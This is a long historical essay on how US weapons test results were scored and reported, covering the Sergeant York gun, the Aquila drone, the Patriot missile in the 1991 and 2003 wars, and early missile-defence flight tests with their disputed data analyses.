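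Their method had weaknesses. Engagements in the same half-hour share a crew, a landscape and a set of attackers, so 1,200 of them provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent tests would. The engagements also measure how well the gun fights, which is not quite the same as how many vehicles survive. Changing the measure after a test is usually suspicious, but self-interest is an unlikely motive here because the Army evaluators who changed it reached a conclusion that their own service did not want.

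The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency kept the original criterion but excluded some trials because it judged that the aircraft in them had posed no threat to the ground force. There is a case for this, since a trial without a threat reveals little about protection. But the agency chose which trials to exclude after they were over, and doing so reduced a sample that other evaluators already considered small. The gun passed on the remaining trials. The agency acknowledged the limitations of the criterion. It also reported that the gun had been available for operations at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The agency estimated that the figure would have been 33% counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

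The office of the Secretary of the Army issued the Army's official position on 22 August 1985. It called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, admitted some shortcomings and dropped the warnings about the criterion. GAO's account suggests that the verdict became more favourable as it moved up the hierarchy. The Pentagon objected that the first evaluation was only a quick look and that later evaluators had more and better data. That may explain the changed conclusion, but not why the Army dropped the warnings.

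The Pentagon test office, which Congress had created after the Army began production, reviewed the same data. It agreed that the gun was an improvement on the Vulcan but called the improvement marginal. It concluded that the gun had not adequately protected the force and broke down too often for combat. Helicopters had fired from beyond the cannon's range, and the gun had shot down too few of them. The Army accepted that the gun was ineffective against these helicopters but pointed out that they had hovered farther away than the gun's designers had planned for.

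The two sides therefore agreed on much of what had happened but judged the gun by different standards. The Army asked whether it was better than the old gun, as its criterion required, while the test office asked whether it was good enough to do its job. The Army's standard was fair for comparing two guns, but being better than the old gun was a poor reason to spend another $3 billion.

Weinberger accepted the test office's evaluation and cancelled the program on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns and the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the improvement was not worth the cost. Politics also favoured cancellation. Congress wanted cuts in weak programs, and one senior congressional aide told Time that the cancellation was vital to Weinberger's standing there. The gun had failed to meet 22 specifications, so Weinberger could hardly have signed the certificate that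 Congress demanded. The test office's report carried so much weight partly because Congress had already made funding depend on a test.

Army officials told Stars and Stripes (1985) that the accelerated schedule had given Ford no time to fix the faults before production. Washington Monthly had already rejected that excuse, arguing that engineers had built the F-16 and other complex machines quickly. GAO thought it impossible to separate the harm done by the schedule from that done by the technical problems. The cancellation cut short most of the work on the test data. Babbitt and colleagues later recovered 271 engagements from 15 of the trials and found that some of the gun's partial automation had worsened its performance.

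### What Congress was told

While the Army was testing the gun, Congress was receiving summaries of the results. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results every year, which it did in short documents called Congressional Data Sheets. In its 1985 report, GAO checked the sheets for eight major weapons against test reports and other records. It found that the services had omitted or inaccurately described important results or related information for all eight.

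The Army had planned to test the Sergeant York's durability over 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles. The Army told Congress only that it had completed fewer events than planned. It did not explain that the original plan was the minimum needed to answer the test's main questions. It also left out the safety faults. Testers had twice found a bent switch arm in a mechanism meant to stop the turret from crushing anyone in its path.

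The Air Force described some test launches of its air-launched cruise missile as partial successes even though the missiles had crashed. The program office counted a launch as a partial success if it achieved any one of its many objectives. Strategic Air Command, which would have used the missiles in a war, counted the same launches as failures. The Navy reported results from the easier test environments for its Aegis air defence system and left out the harder ones. The Navy also did not mention that its head had suspended operational testing of the Tomahawk cruise missile in 1982 and again in 1983.

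In the Navy and the Air Force, the independent test agencies prepared the first drafts, so program offices had not written most of these summaries. Most of the faults that GAO found were already in those drafts, and later reviewers left them in. GAO thought vague instructions were one cause. Air Force officials said they had left out possible trouble with the B-1B's electronics because nobody had proved it yet, and a staffing problem with the cruise missile because they expected to solve it. Neither reason requires dishonesty, but in both cases Congress was not told about a risk while it was deciding on funding. GAO was looking for missing weaknesses, so its review cannot show whether the services also left out good news. The Pentagon accepted the criticism and gave the new test office responsibility for the sheets.

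### Aquila: 7 flights out of 105

The Army's Aquila drone shows how much the scoring could still matter after the reforms. The small unmanned aircraft carried a television camera and a laser, and was supposed to fly over enemy territory, find vehicles and direct artillery at them. In 1978 the Army expected to pay $563 million for a program with 780 aircraft, but by 1987 the estimate had risen to about $2 billion for 376.

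Soldiers operated the Aquila drone in a test at Fort Hood, Texas, between November 1986 and March 1987. According to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987), it completed every required step, from launching on time to being recovered safely, on only 7 of the 105 flights counted in the results. The Army had set a separate criterion for each step. The table covers a mission to direct conventional artillery at stationary vehicles.

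| Step | Required | Achieved | After a change in the counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% | 50% |
| Complete the flight and recovery | 70% | 84% | – |
| Find a group of stationary vehicles | 30% | 12% | – |
| Direct the artillery accurately | 85% | 39% | 78% |

Requirements that may each look reasonable can combine into a low overall success rate, because a mission succeeds only if every step does. Multiplying the four gives 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 14%, so an Aquila that exactly met the Army's criteria would have failed on about six missions out of seven. GAO calculated overall success rates of 9 to 24%, depending on the kind of mission. The Pentagon test office had approved the test plans, but nobody had analysed whether a drone that met the criteria would be useful in a war.

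The last column shows how the scores could rise after the flights. Of the 105 launches, 36 were on time. The Army's test agency then excused delays caused by a failure on the previous mission, which raised the number to 53, although those launches were still late for a commander waiting for the drone. The change to the artillery score is better justified. The original rule used the average distance of a volley from the target, so a volley could fail even if one shell landed close enough to disable a vehicle. The agency suggested counting a volley as a success if at least one shell landed that close.

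Aquila's reported reliability depended even more on the scoring. The Army calculated that Aquila could complete a mission without a serious technical failure 69% of the time, close to the required 75%. The figure was 49% when failures caused by the soldiers were included, but the Army had set no requirement for that measure. Both figures excluded faults that appeared before the launch order, because test officials told GAO that they did not issue the order if they discovered a fault that would prevent a mission.

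GAO's auditors attended three of the five conferences at which Army officials scored the failures. The contractor's representatives argued for more lenient scores, and the officials often agreed without checking. In one case a representative said that a failed launch should not count as a mission failure because a backup aircraft was available, but did not mention that the crew had tried the backup and found it unusable. Federal law already barred the contractor's employees from helping to evaluate an operational test. The Pentagon replied that they had only given technical advice and could not have had undue influence because they had no vote.

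The Pentagon accepted GAO's concerns as valid but found its tone "unduly harsh", and blamed most of the trouble on soldiers who had not yet learned to use the drone. Better search methods probably would have helped, since testers compared looking for vehicles through Aquila's camera to searching a landscape through a soda straw. But training could not make the camera see through camouflage or repair a faulty launcher. The Army postponed its production decision to 1988 and planned another test of how well operators could find targets. They would search smaller areas for uncamouflaged vehicles, with the Aquila attached to a manned aeroplane.

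## The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

In January and February 1991, while an American-led coalition fought to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, Iraq fired about 80 Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. These attacks gave the Patriot missile its first real trial against ballistic missiles. Its crews recorded very little, whereas observers could at least see where the Aquila drone flew when soldiers tested it at Fort Hood.

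American planners feared that Israel would strike back and alienate important members of the coalition. According to *Placebo Defense* (Mitchell, 2000), a critical history of the official claims, they sent Patriots to Israel partly to calm the public there. Television viewers saw what looked like one Scud after another exploding in the night sky. People's belief that Patriot worked was enough to keep Israel out of the war.

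### What a "probable kill" meant

The American company Raytheon built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the Army adapted it for use against short-range ballistic missiles in the late 1980s. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three of the newest interceptors. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that emergency production raised the number in the region to about 600 by the end of January 1991.

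Iraq had also modified its Scud missiles, lengthening the fuel tanks and shrinking the warhead, which doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. The new version came down at about two kilometres per second, faster than the Soviet missiles the Army had prepared Patriot for. It often broke up on the way down, and the warhead then fell ahead of a stream of debris.

In 1993 the American Physical Society, an association of physicists, appointed a panel to examine the Patriot dispute. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, by panel members Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), describes how an engagement works. A ground radar finds the incoming Scud, and a computer predicts its path. The interceptor flies out, then turns to meet the Scud almost head-on. On the way, it picks up radar signals reflected from the Scud and relays them to the ground, where the computer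 calculates steering commands and sends them back.

The interceptor can destroy a Scud without hitting it. When a small radar in its fuse detects the target, its warhead explodes and throws out about 900 metal pellets of 50 grams each. The pellets are likely to destroy the Scud's warhead only if the explosion is within five to ten metres of it. The two missiles could approach each other at three kilometres per second, so a delay of three thousandths of a second could move the explosion by nine metres.

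Theodore Postol (1992), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became Patriot's best-known critic, compared the interceptor to a shotgun. The pellets spread out as they fly, so a miss of 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to damage the target as a miss of 10 metres.

The operator's screen displayed a "probable kill" when the interceptor stopped transmitting at about the time the computer had calculated for its explosion. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the system could not determine whether the pellets had hit anything. It could only distinguish interceptors that had exploded near the predicted point from those that had found no target and destroyed themselves.

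The program's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance. The pellets would then be about 36 times sparser and would have little or no chance of destroying the warhead, but the system would still record a kill. It could also record a kill when the interceptor had followed a piece of fuel tank. The committee found that crews had fired at least 45% of the war's 158 interceptors at debris or false targets.

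The signal was fair evidence that an interceptor had flown where the computer sent it and exploded on time, but very poor evidence of what happened to the Scud, because the computer checked the explosion against its own prediction. Israeli officers discovered this within days. Reuven Pedatzur (1992), an Israeli defence analyst, described a wartime study in which Israeli experts worked with people from Raytheon and the US Army. On the first day that batteries operated in Israel, their crews reported hits on missiles that then exploded on the ground.

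### From 41 out of 42 to 9%

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon factory that Patriot had engaged 42 Scuds and intercepted 41. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Remarks to Raytheon Missile Systems Plant Employees* (1991) records his caveat that not every intercept meant total destruction, but he also called Patriot "proof positive that missile defense works".

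The Army then lowered its figure several times. The last row of the table comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 | Scuds "intercepted" among those engaged |
| March 1991 | 96% | Overall success, as officials told Congress |
| May 1991 | 69% | Overall success; by early 1992 this meant a warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the defended area |
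| April 1992 | 59% | Overall success after the Army re-examined its data |
| April 1992 | 25% | Engagements in which the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead |
| September 1992 | 9% | Engagements for which GAO found the strongest evidence of this |

Much of the fall came from how "intercept" was defined. Mitchell reports that Brigadier General Robert Drolet, who had written the Army's assessment, explained under questioning that a successful intercept meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had passed in the sky. By that definition, the president's figure of 41 intercepts out of 42 could have been true even if the Patriots had stopped no Scuds.

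The Army's 59% figure combined claimed success rates of 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. Patriots had engaged about 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, so the Army was claiming about 26 successes against 44 Scuds. Sullivan and colleagues divide these successes into 22 "warhead kills" and four "mission kills". The Army believed that Patriot had knocked the Scud off course in two of the mission kills and had weakened the explosion in the other two.

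According to *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service study, the Army defined a failure, or "no kill", as a full explosion on the ground that caused significant damage. The Army's definitions did not make clear how to score a warhead that exploded harmlessly in the desert.

The 25% amounted to about 11 Scuds. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the Army trusted these scores more than the others, not that it was certain of them. GAO found strong evidence for about four of the 11. For example, searchers had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar had shown a Scud slowing dramatically after an intercept, with debris in the air. For the other seven, the evidence was mostly computer data showing that a Patriot had engaged the Scud,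 and reports of no damage on the ground.

The 9% measures the quality of the records, though people have often quoted it as Patriot's success rate. A Patriot could have destroyed a warhead that nobody recovered. GAO subtitled its report "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". A later Stars and Stripes article, *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, quotes the figure as 9% of Patriot "launches". This would make about 14 successes instead of four, since crews usually launched at least two interceptors at each Scud.

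Accounts differ on whether officials lied. Mitchell argues that the Pentagon deliberately deceived the public. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that many who made the wartime claims, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably did not know they were false. It blamed the confusion of war, the misleading signal and poor searches for damage. This explanation is plausible for the war, when the crews' screens were indicating kills, but less so for the following year, when the Army had time to check.

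By then, according to Hildreth, Patriot's reputation was also helping to justify requests for money to improve it and for more spending on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program to develop ballistic missile defences. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) quoted a Raytheon spokesman as saying that Patriot was "very, very important" to the company's finances.

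### How the Army kept score

The Patriot program office, which managed the missile system, ran both of the Army's studies of its performance. The scoring team had nine officials from that office and related Army offices, supported by between three and nine employees of Raytheon, which made Patriot. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis.

Those who assessed Patriot's performance had little data because the system had no built-in recorder. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that portable recorders were available, but American commanders decided against them for fear that they would cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them on the batteries they controlled. American operators could press a button to print what the system was tracking at that moment, but few people remember to do that during a missile attack. Hildreth found such printouts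 for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

For most of the rest, the Army relied heavily on reports written afterwards. Hildreth gave an example of how badly such reports can mislead. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar recordings later showed that officers had misremembered whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

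The program office was still claiming 70% in February 1992, and Davis examined the two main documents behind that claim. One was a spreadsheet that an Army training office had compiled from telephone calls. In several cases operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Other entries listed a warhead as destroyed when the notes recorded only that the Scud had changed course, and some entries had no supporting notes. The official responsible said he was not surprised. He said he had made the spreadsheet to keep colleagues up to date and had never intended it as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

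The other document was a draft survey of damage in Saudi Arabia by one engineer from the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, who spent 24 days in the country. It covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the program office cited it for all of them. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, by which time people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead was of a fuel tank.

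The survey also counted a warhead as destroyed in the air by Patriot unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. If ten live warheads landed in open desert and searchers found only three of the craters, the other seven would count as successes, so a less thorough search would produce a better score. Many of the Scuds that the Army claimed as warhead kills had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas.

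A dud warhead was also weak evidence that a Patriot had hit a Scud. Of the four duds the Army reported recovering, one had landed in Israel before any Patriots were there. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that other Scuds that nobody had fired at also broke up and landed as duds or partly burned. The Army would have cited the same condition as proof of a hit if a Patriot had gone off nearby.

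Charles Zraket, a former head of the MITRE research organisation, defended the use of damage surveys before the committee. He argued that 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would flatten most houses, so the absence of such damage where a warhead had fallen in a town was good evidence that it had not exploded. This is reasonable for Tel Aviv, where Israeli teams inspected the damage quickly after each attack. The argument doesn't help with the empty parts of Saudi Arabia. The Army put the success rate at 70% in Saudi Arabia, where the surveys were poor, and 40% in Israel, where they were good. The conditions of the fighting may explain part of the gap, but counting missing evidence as success would also produce a gap like this.

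The program office responded to criticism by dropping the spreadsheet, collecting more records from individual units and sending a team to Israel to discuss why Israeli officials had reached such different conclusions. This work produced the revised figure of 59%. Major General Jay Garner told the committee that the Army knew Patriot had succeeded but had no scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. The committee replied that the new assessment had many of the same faults as the old one.

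### Evidence from television

Postol's first argument, published in the winter of 1991–92, was a calculation that attacks on Israel had damaged more apartments and injured more people after the Patriots arrived than before. Robert Stein, a Raytheon manager, reinterpreted the same data and found that serious damage had fallen. The increase that Postol found was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

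Postol and George Lewis, an MIT colleague, then turned to television footage. According to Mitchell, Lewis had noticed that some supposed hits looked like misses in slow motion. News cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude fell nearly 70 metres between frames, so Postol and Lewis could use the distance it moved on screen as a scale. The glow of the exploding Patriot stayed almost still in the sky, which gave them a fixed point to measure from.

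Postol and Lewis took the first frame in which the glow appeared and measured the distance from the centre of the glow to the Scud. The Patriot had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, so the Scud could have moved by up to one jump between the explosion and the frame they measured. If the gap on the screen was three jumps, the real gap at the moment of the explosion was at least two jumps, or about 140 metres. At lower altitudes, where the air had slowed the warhead by half, it would still have been over 60 metres. Since the pellets were effective only within about ten metres, Postol and Lewis called every such case a clear miss.

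They scored 32 attempts to hit a Scud in this way and found 24 clear misses. In the other eight, the glow covered the Scud. This did not show whether the Patriot had hit or missed, because the glow on film extended far beyond the range of the pellets, so they checked what came out of the glow and whether a flash followed on the ground. Including engagements that the camera had only partly captured, they assessed 29 in all. They counted 28 as failures and could not score the other because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area. The film suggested that a Patriot had hit a Scud in a few cases, but they found no evidence that it had destroyed the warhead in any of them.

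The Army's 59% success rate would mean that Patriot failed in only 18 of the 44 engagements, but the videos show 28 failures. The Army's figure is therefore too high, even if Patriot succeeded in every engagement that nobody filmed.

Several experts rejected the use of video to judge intercepts. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington research institute, told the House committee that after a perfect intercept the slow camera would nearly always show the explosion behind the Scud. A single camera also cannot record depth. In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter to a member of the committee, GAO agreed that nobody could rely on the tapes to count hits or misses, and added that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. But GAO based this on interviews and documents, not on its own technical review of the videos. One document was an Army study that had mainly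 used edited news broadcasts, whereas Postol and Lewis had sought out uncut tapes.

Sullivan and colleagues examined nine objections and rejected most of them. They agreed that the camera was slow and did not record depth, but replied that Postol and Lewis never claimed to measure an exact distance. Video that can't distinguish a hit from a near miss can still show a wide miss. The panel concluded that Patriot had very probably performed very poorly and that the Army should have used the tapes. But the panel did not measure the tapes itself, and one of its six members doubted that the bright object in the films was always the warhead.

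Raytheon's side replied in the same journal with *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999). The paper argued that Postol and Lewis had made success almost impossible, because a Patriot practically had to make the Scud disintegrate to pass all their tests. It said a few pellets through the fuse could disable a warhead without visibly changing its fall. It also said Postol and Lewis had scored one Patriot engagement as a failure although the warhead was recovered unexploded.

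Stein and colleagues sorted the 29 cases by the best evidence for each. They accepted eight as failures because these involved extensive damage on the ground. Four others rested on clear misses alone. For these they offered a counterexample, a calculated intercept in which a Patriot crossed the Scud's path at 30 degrees and exploded close enough to destroy it. To a camera looking almost straight up the Scud's path, the explosion would have seemed 3.8 jumps away. The geometry is sound, so the three-jump rule can fail. But Postol and Lewis reported that a camera had come close to such an end-on view in only one of their 32 attempts.

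If only those 12 failures are valid, the contradiction with the Army's 18 disappears. Most of the other 17 cases depended on flashes on the ground. Sullivan and colleagues thought the flashes came from exploding warheads, because the Scud's explosive contained aluminium that would keep burning for a visible fraction of a second. Stein and colleagues replied that a heavy object can produce a flash just by hitting the ground fast, as a non-explosive anti-tank missile had done in American tests. They added that the Army used "dud" only for warheads recovered fairly intact, so more than four warheads might have failed to explode.

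One of the filmed Scuds had a warhead known to be a dud, and the film shows no flash, even though a dud also hits the ground fast. A flash appeared in all nine other cases in the main group where the camera followed the object to the ground. This slightly favours Postol and Lewis, though they were not certain that the camera had followed the dud all the way down. Their figure of zero is harder to defend than their general conclusion, because Stein and colleagues describe recovered Scud parts with holes from Patriot fragments. Patriot probably destroyed or disabled a few warheads, far fewer than the Army claimed. The official Israeli view was similar. Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, and Dan Shomron, Israel's military chief during the war, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

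The Army kept its score for each Scud classified. Publishing the scores could have narrowed the dispute by letting outsiders compare them with the films. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study the classified data and the videos together. The Pentagon declined, saying that another independent review would add little. Raytheon's engineers did accept the panel's broader recommendation that both independent experts and people who know the system should help judge a weapon.

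### The investigation of Theodore Postol

Postol was a part-time consultant to government agencies and had access to classified information, and he had attended two classified briefings on Patriot at Raytheon's headquarters. After he published his article on the damage in Israel, Raytheon officials argued that it drew on classified material, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*.

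In March 1992 an investigator from the Defense Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, visited Postol. According to Postol, the investigator told him that the government considered the article classified and that he could lose his security clearance if he discussed his findings in public. Postol said he had used only newspapers and publicly available videotape, and accused the Army and Raytheon of trying to intimidate him. He testified to the House committee soon afterwards, and its chairman, John Conyers, asked military officials why they had classified the article.

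A week later the Pentagon announced it had dropped the investigation because it could not determine whether Postol had based the article on classified information or on his own knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman, Major Peter Keating, denied that anyone had tried to intimidate Postol, but added that the Army had not called him completely blameless. Conyers said it was unacceptable to use classification to suppress public debate.

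The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to ask questions, since a person who has attended secret briefings may accidentally reveal something from them. But its explanation for stopping shows how much power the rule gave officials. If investigators cannot distinguish a secret from something a physicist can work out, they can accuse any well-informed critic who holds a clearance, and the critic cannot disprove the accusation.

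### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO traced the failure to the computer's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds to predict a Scud's position. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could store only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tenth. The error grew from 0.0034 seconds after an hour to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours, long enough for a Scud to travel almost 700 metres.

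After the radar detects an object, the computer calculates the range gate, a small region of the sky in which to look for the object next. The clock error shifted this region away from the real missile. The program office said that the system would lose the target if the shift reached 50%. On 11 February the office received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after eight hours of continuous operation. Because the shift grew in proportion to operating time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours.

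Nobody in the program office did that calculation. Its officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long, because the Army had designed Patriot to move frequently and operate for only a few hours in one place. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long was too long. By 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The corrected software arrived the next day. Until then the crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

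The Israelis had found the fault with the same kind of recorder that American commanders had rejected as too risky. The failure also showed a problem with counting successes only among the Scuds that Patriot engaged. The battery did not fire at the deadliest Scud of the war, so a strict count would leave that Scud out. Sullivan and colleagues include it among their 44.

### The perfect record of 2003

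The Army had spent $3 billion improving Patriot by the time the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. During that war, the American headquarters in Qatar announced that the system had destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

In October the Army was still claiming a perfect record. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, called this "at best, a wild twisting of the facts" in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). She had read a report by the Army command in charge of the batteries, which listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts. One of the other 14 missiles had blown itself up shortly after launch. Nine out of nine and nine out of 23 can both be correct, depending on which missiles are counted. A fair score would leave out missiles that threatened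 nobody or flew beyond Patriot's reach, but include any that a battery should have stopped and did not.

Patriots also shot down two allied jets in that war and nearly shot down a third. In April Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who headed the Pentagon's missile defence agency, told a Senate panel that the system's overall performance had been "very good", though he acknowledged that problems might remain. A crew that fires at anything resembling a missile will miss fewer missiles but hit more friendly aircraft, and a count of Iraqi missiles destroyed leaves out those aircraft.

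## Flight tests of missile defences, 1984–2026

Patriot protects a city or an air base from short-range missiles, and its use in wars has provided some evidence of how well it works. The United States has also spent decades trying to stop long-range nuclear missiles, whose warheads travel through space. Nobody has ever fired one at the country, so the evidence for these defences comes from test flights, which the government designs, scores and can keep secret.

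### A real hit and a planned fake

In June 1984 an Army interceptor collided with a mock warhead in space. This was the fourth and last flight of the Homing Overlay Experiment, which tested whether an interceptor could find a warhead with its own infrared (heat) sensor and destroy it by ramming. The first three flights had missed. The result helped the case for the Strategic Defense Initiative. After the country had spent about $30 billion on that program, members of Congress began to ask whether the Army had rigged the test.

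The Pentagon planned to deceive Soviet leaders by making an interceptor's near miss look like a hit, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). It wanted them to overrate American defences and bargain differently over arms control. The plan was in force for the first two flights but did not affect their outcomes. The Pentagon dropped it before the third, though some of the equipment stayed on the target.

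GAO concluded from the records that the 1984 interception was nonetheless real. The collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target, and the interceptor had steered by its own sensor rather than following a radio beacon. However, the Army had made the target easier to see in infrared. GAO thought this reasonable, since nobody knew how well the sensor would perform, and found that the Army had not misrepresented the experiment. The Pentagon had not told Congress about the deception plan or the enhanced target.

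GAO's verdict seems a little generous. The flight proved that an interceptor could steer itself into a bright object in space, which was a considerable achievement, but it was weaker evidence that one could hit a target of ordinary brightness. A member of Congress who did not know the target had been enhanced could not have recognised this limitation. If the Pentagon's plan to deceive the Soviet Union had worked, Congress would have heard the same false result.

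### How the software was to find the warhead

By the 1990s the main difficulty was decoys, objects released with a warhead to confuse the defender's sensors. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it keeps pace with a heavy warhead. Teams led by Raytheon and Boeing were competing to build a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that finds the target with its own sensor and destroys it by collision. The company TRW wrote the software that would choose the target for Boeing's vehicle.

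In Integrated Flight Test 1A, on 24 June 1997, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys, and the sensor recorded the infrared radiation they gave off. The test did not include an intercept attempt. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the fullest public account, describes the flight as an experiment meant to reduce the risk of later tests. Officials wanted to know whether the sensor worked in space and how the objects appeared in its data. They decided only just before the flight to use the data to check TRW's software as well.

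The sensor's silicon detectors turned the radiation from the objects into electrical signals and sent the measurements to the ground. The next step was tracking, which means working out which measurements belong to the same object. TRW's software then calculated a few "features" of each object's signal, such as the way it fluctuated, and compared them with reference data, which were predictions of what each object should look like at that point in the flight. Finally, it ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In a real attack, the kill vehicle would do all this on board and steer towards the top-ranked object.

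TRW produced the predictions by running 1,000 computer simulations of the objects and the sensor, which gave a range of likely feature values for each object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warhead should have a brightness between 9 and 11 and a balloon between 13 and 15. A reading of 10 then points to the warhead. But if a faulty sensor reads 4 units too high, a warhead with a brightness of 10 will read as 14, and the software will take it for the balloon. The software could make the same mistake with an accurate sensor if the enemy's warhead were brighter than TRW had predicted. The method therefore depends on accurate measurements and on good advance knowledge of the enemy's warheads and decoys.

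### A warm sensor and an "excellent" result

The detectors must be very cold, because warm ones produce noise that can hide a weak signal. An obstruction in the cooling system's gas flow left them 20 to 30% warmer than intended. The power supply added more noise. The rocket also turned more slowly than a kill vehicle would, so the software that removed background noise sometimes removed the objects' signals too.

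Before the flight, Boeing and the program office knew about the cooling problem, and Boeing's engineers knew that the power supply was noisy. Because of these faults, Boeing decided before the launch not to judge the sensor by most of the numerical requirements it had set. Dropping a requirement before a test is more honest than dropping it after a failure, but it left the flight with hardly any success criteria, so Boeing could choose how to describe the outcome. The table compares what Boeing and TRW reported on 22 August 1997 with other evidence that GAO collected.

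| Requirement | Reported in August 1997 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep false alarms below a set level | Failed by more than 200 to 1 | Noise from the power supply was the main cause |
| Cool the detectors to a set temperature | Failed, but the detectors worked | Fluctuating temperatures interrupted the signals early in the flight |
| Measure infrared radiation to a set precision | Met in one wavelength band, failed in another | Boeing had not calibrated the sensor for such high temperatures |
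| Detect objects with a set probability | Met | In December the contractors called the probability lower than expected |
| Detect objects at a set distance | Exceeded | Boeing's chief scientist later called the flight unsuitable for measuring this |

The claim about distance is difficult to check. Boeing said that the sensor had detected the objects at 107% of the required distance, but a revised report gave the detection distance as about two-thirds of the "nominal" distance. Boeing's engineers saw no contradiction, because "nominal" meant what a properly working sensor would achieve. Both figures can be right only if such a sensor would detect the objects at about 1.6 times the required distance (1.07 ÷ 0.67). That is possible, but neither company could show GAO a document that gave the nominal distance.

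The false alarms matter more for the claim about the software. A false alarm is a detection of an object that is not there, and a large number of them could overwhelm a computer tracking real objects. TRW's automatic tracking was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand, which no engineer would be there to do in combat. The software then ranked the objects that the engineer had separated from the noise, and the contractors reported that it had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys.

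The software also received only 17 of the roughly 54 seconds of data that the sensor collected. Most of the excluded data came from the start, when the temperature was fluctuating and the signals kept dropping out. TRW had designed the software to abandon an object after a gap in the data, so the interruptions would have made it start again. Even critics generally accept that these early data were too poor to be of much use, but a kill vehicle with the same fault in a war would have had to cope with similar data.

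The last seconds are more disputed. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer who was suing the company, alleged that TRW left them out because the software was choosing a decoy. A team of scientists who reviewed TRW's work said TRW's analysis stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that it stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing said the images blurred as the sensor flew past, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. GAO could not confirm that this accounted for all the missing seconds.

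The Pentagon's later *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) reported about seven more seconds of usable data. During those seconds the software still ranked the mock warhead first, but the probability it assigned to one decoy rose significantly near the end. Some critics thought that 11 seconds were usable and that the software would eventually have picked the decoy. Two of the reviewing scientists replied that a kill vehicle would already have chosen its target by then. The published evidence does not show the software choosing a decoy, but the data TRW left out were less reassuring than the data it used.

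TRW also changed its predictions after the flight. Several of the predicted ranges changed between its first report, on 13 August, and its second, nine days later. TRW blamed an error in a part of the software that filled gaps in the signals. Godfrey found this mostly plausible but pointed out that only someone who repeated the simulations could confirm it. A later revision shrank all the ranges by a factor of about 2.5. Godfrey could verify that this revision corrected a scaling mistake, because the simulation results behind it had not changed. Engineers often have good reasons to revise a prediction, especially when the sensor has run too warm. But a match between data and predictions is weaker evidence if the analysts saw the data before they finalised the predictions.

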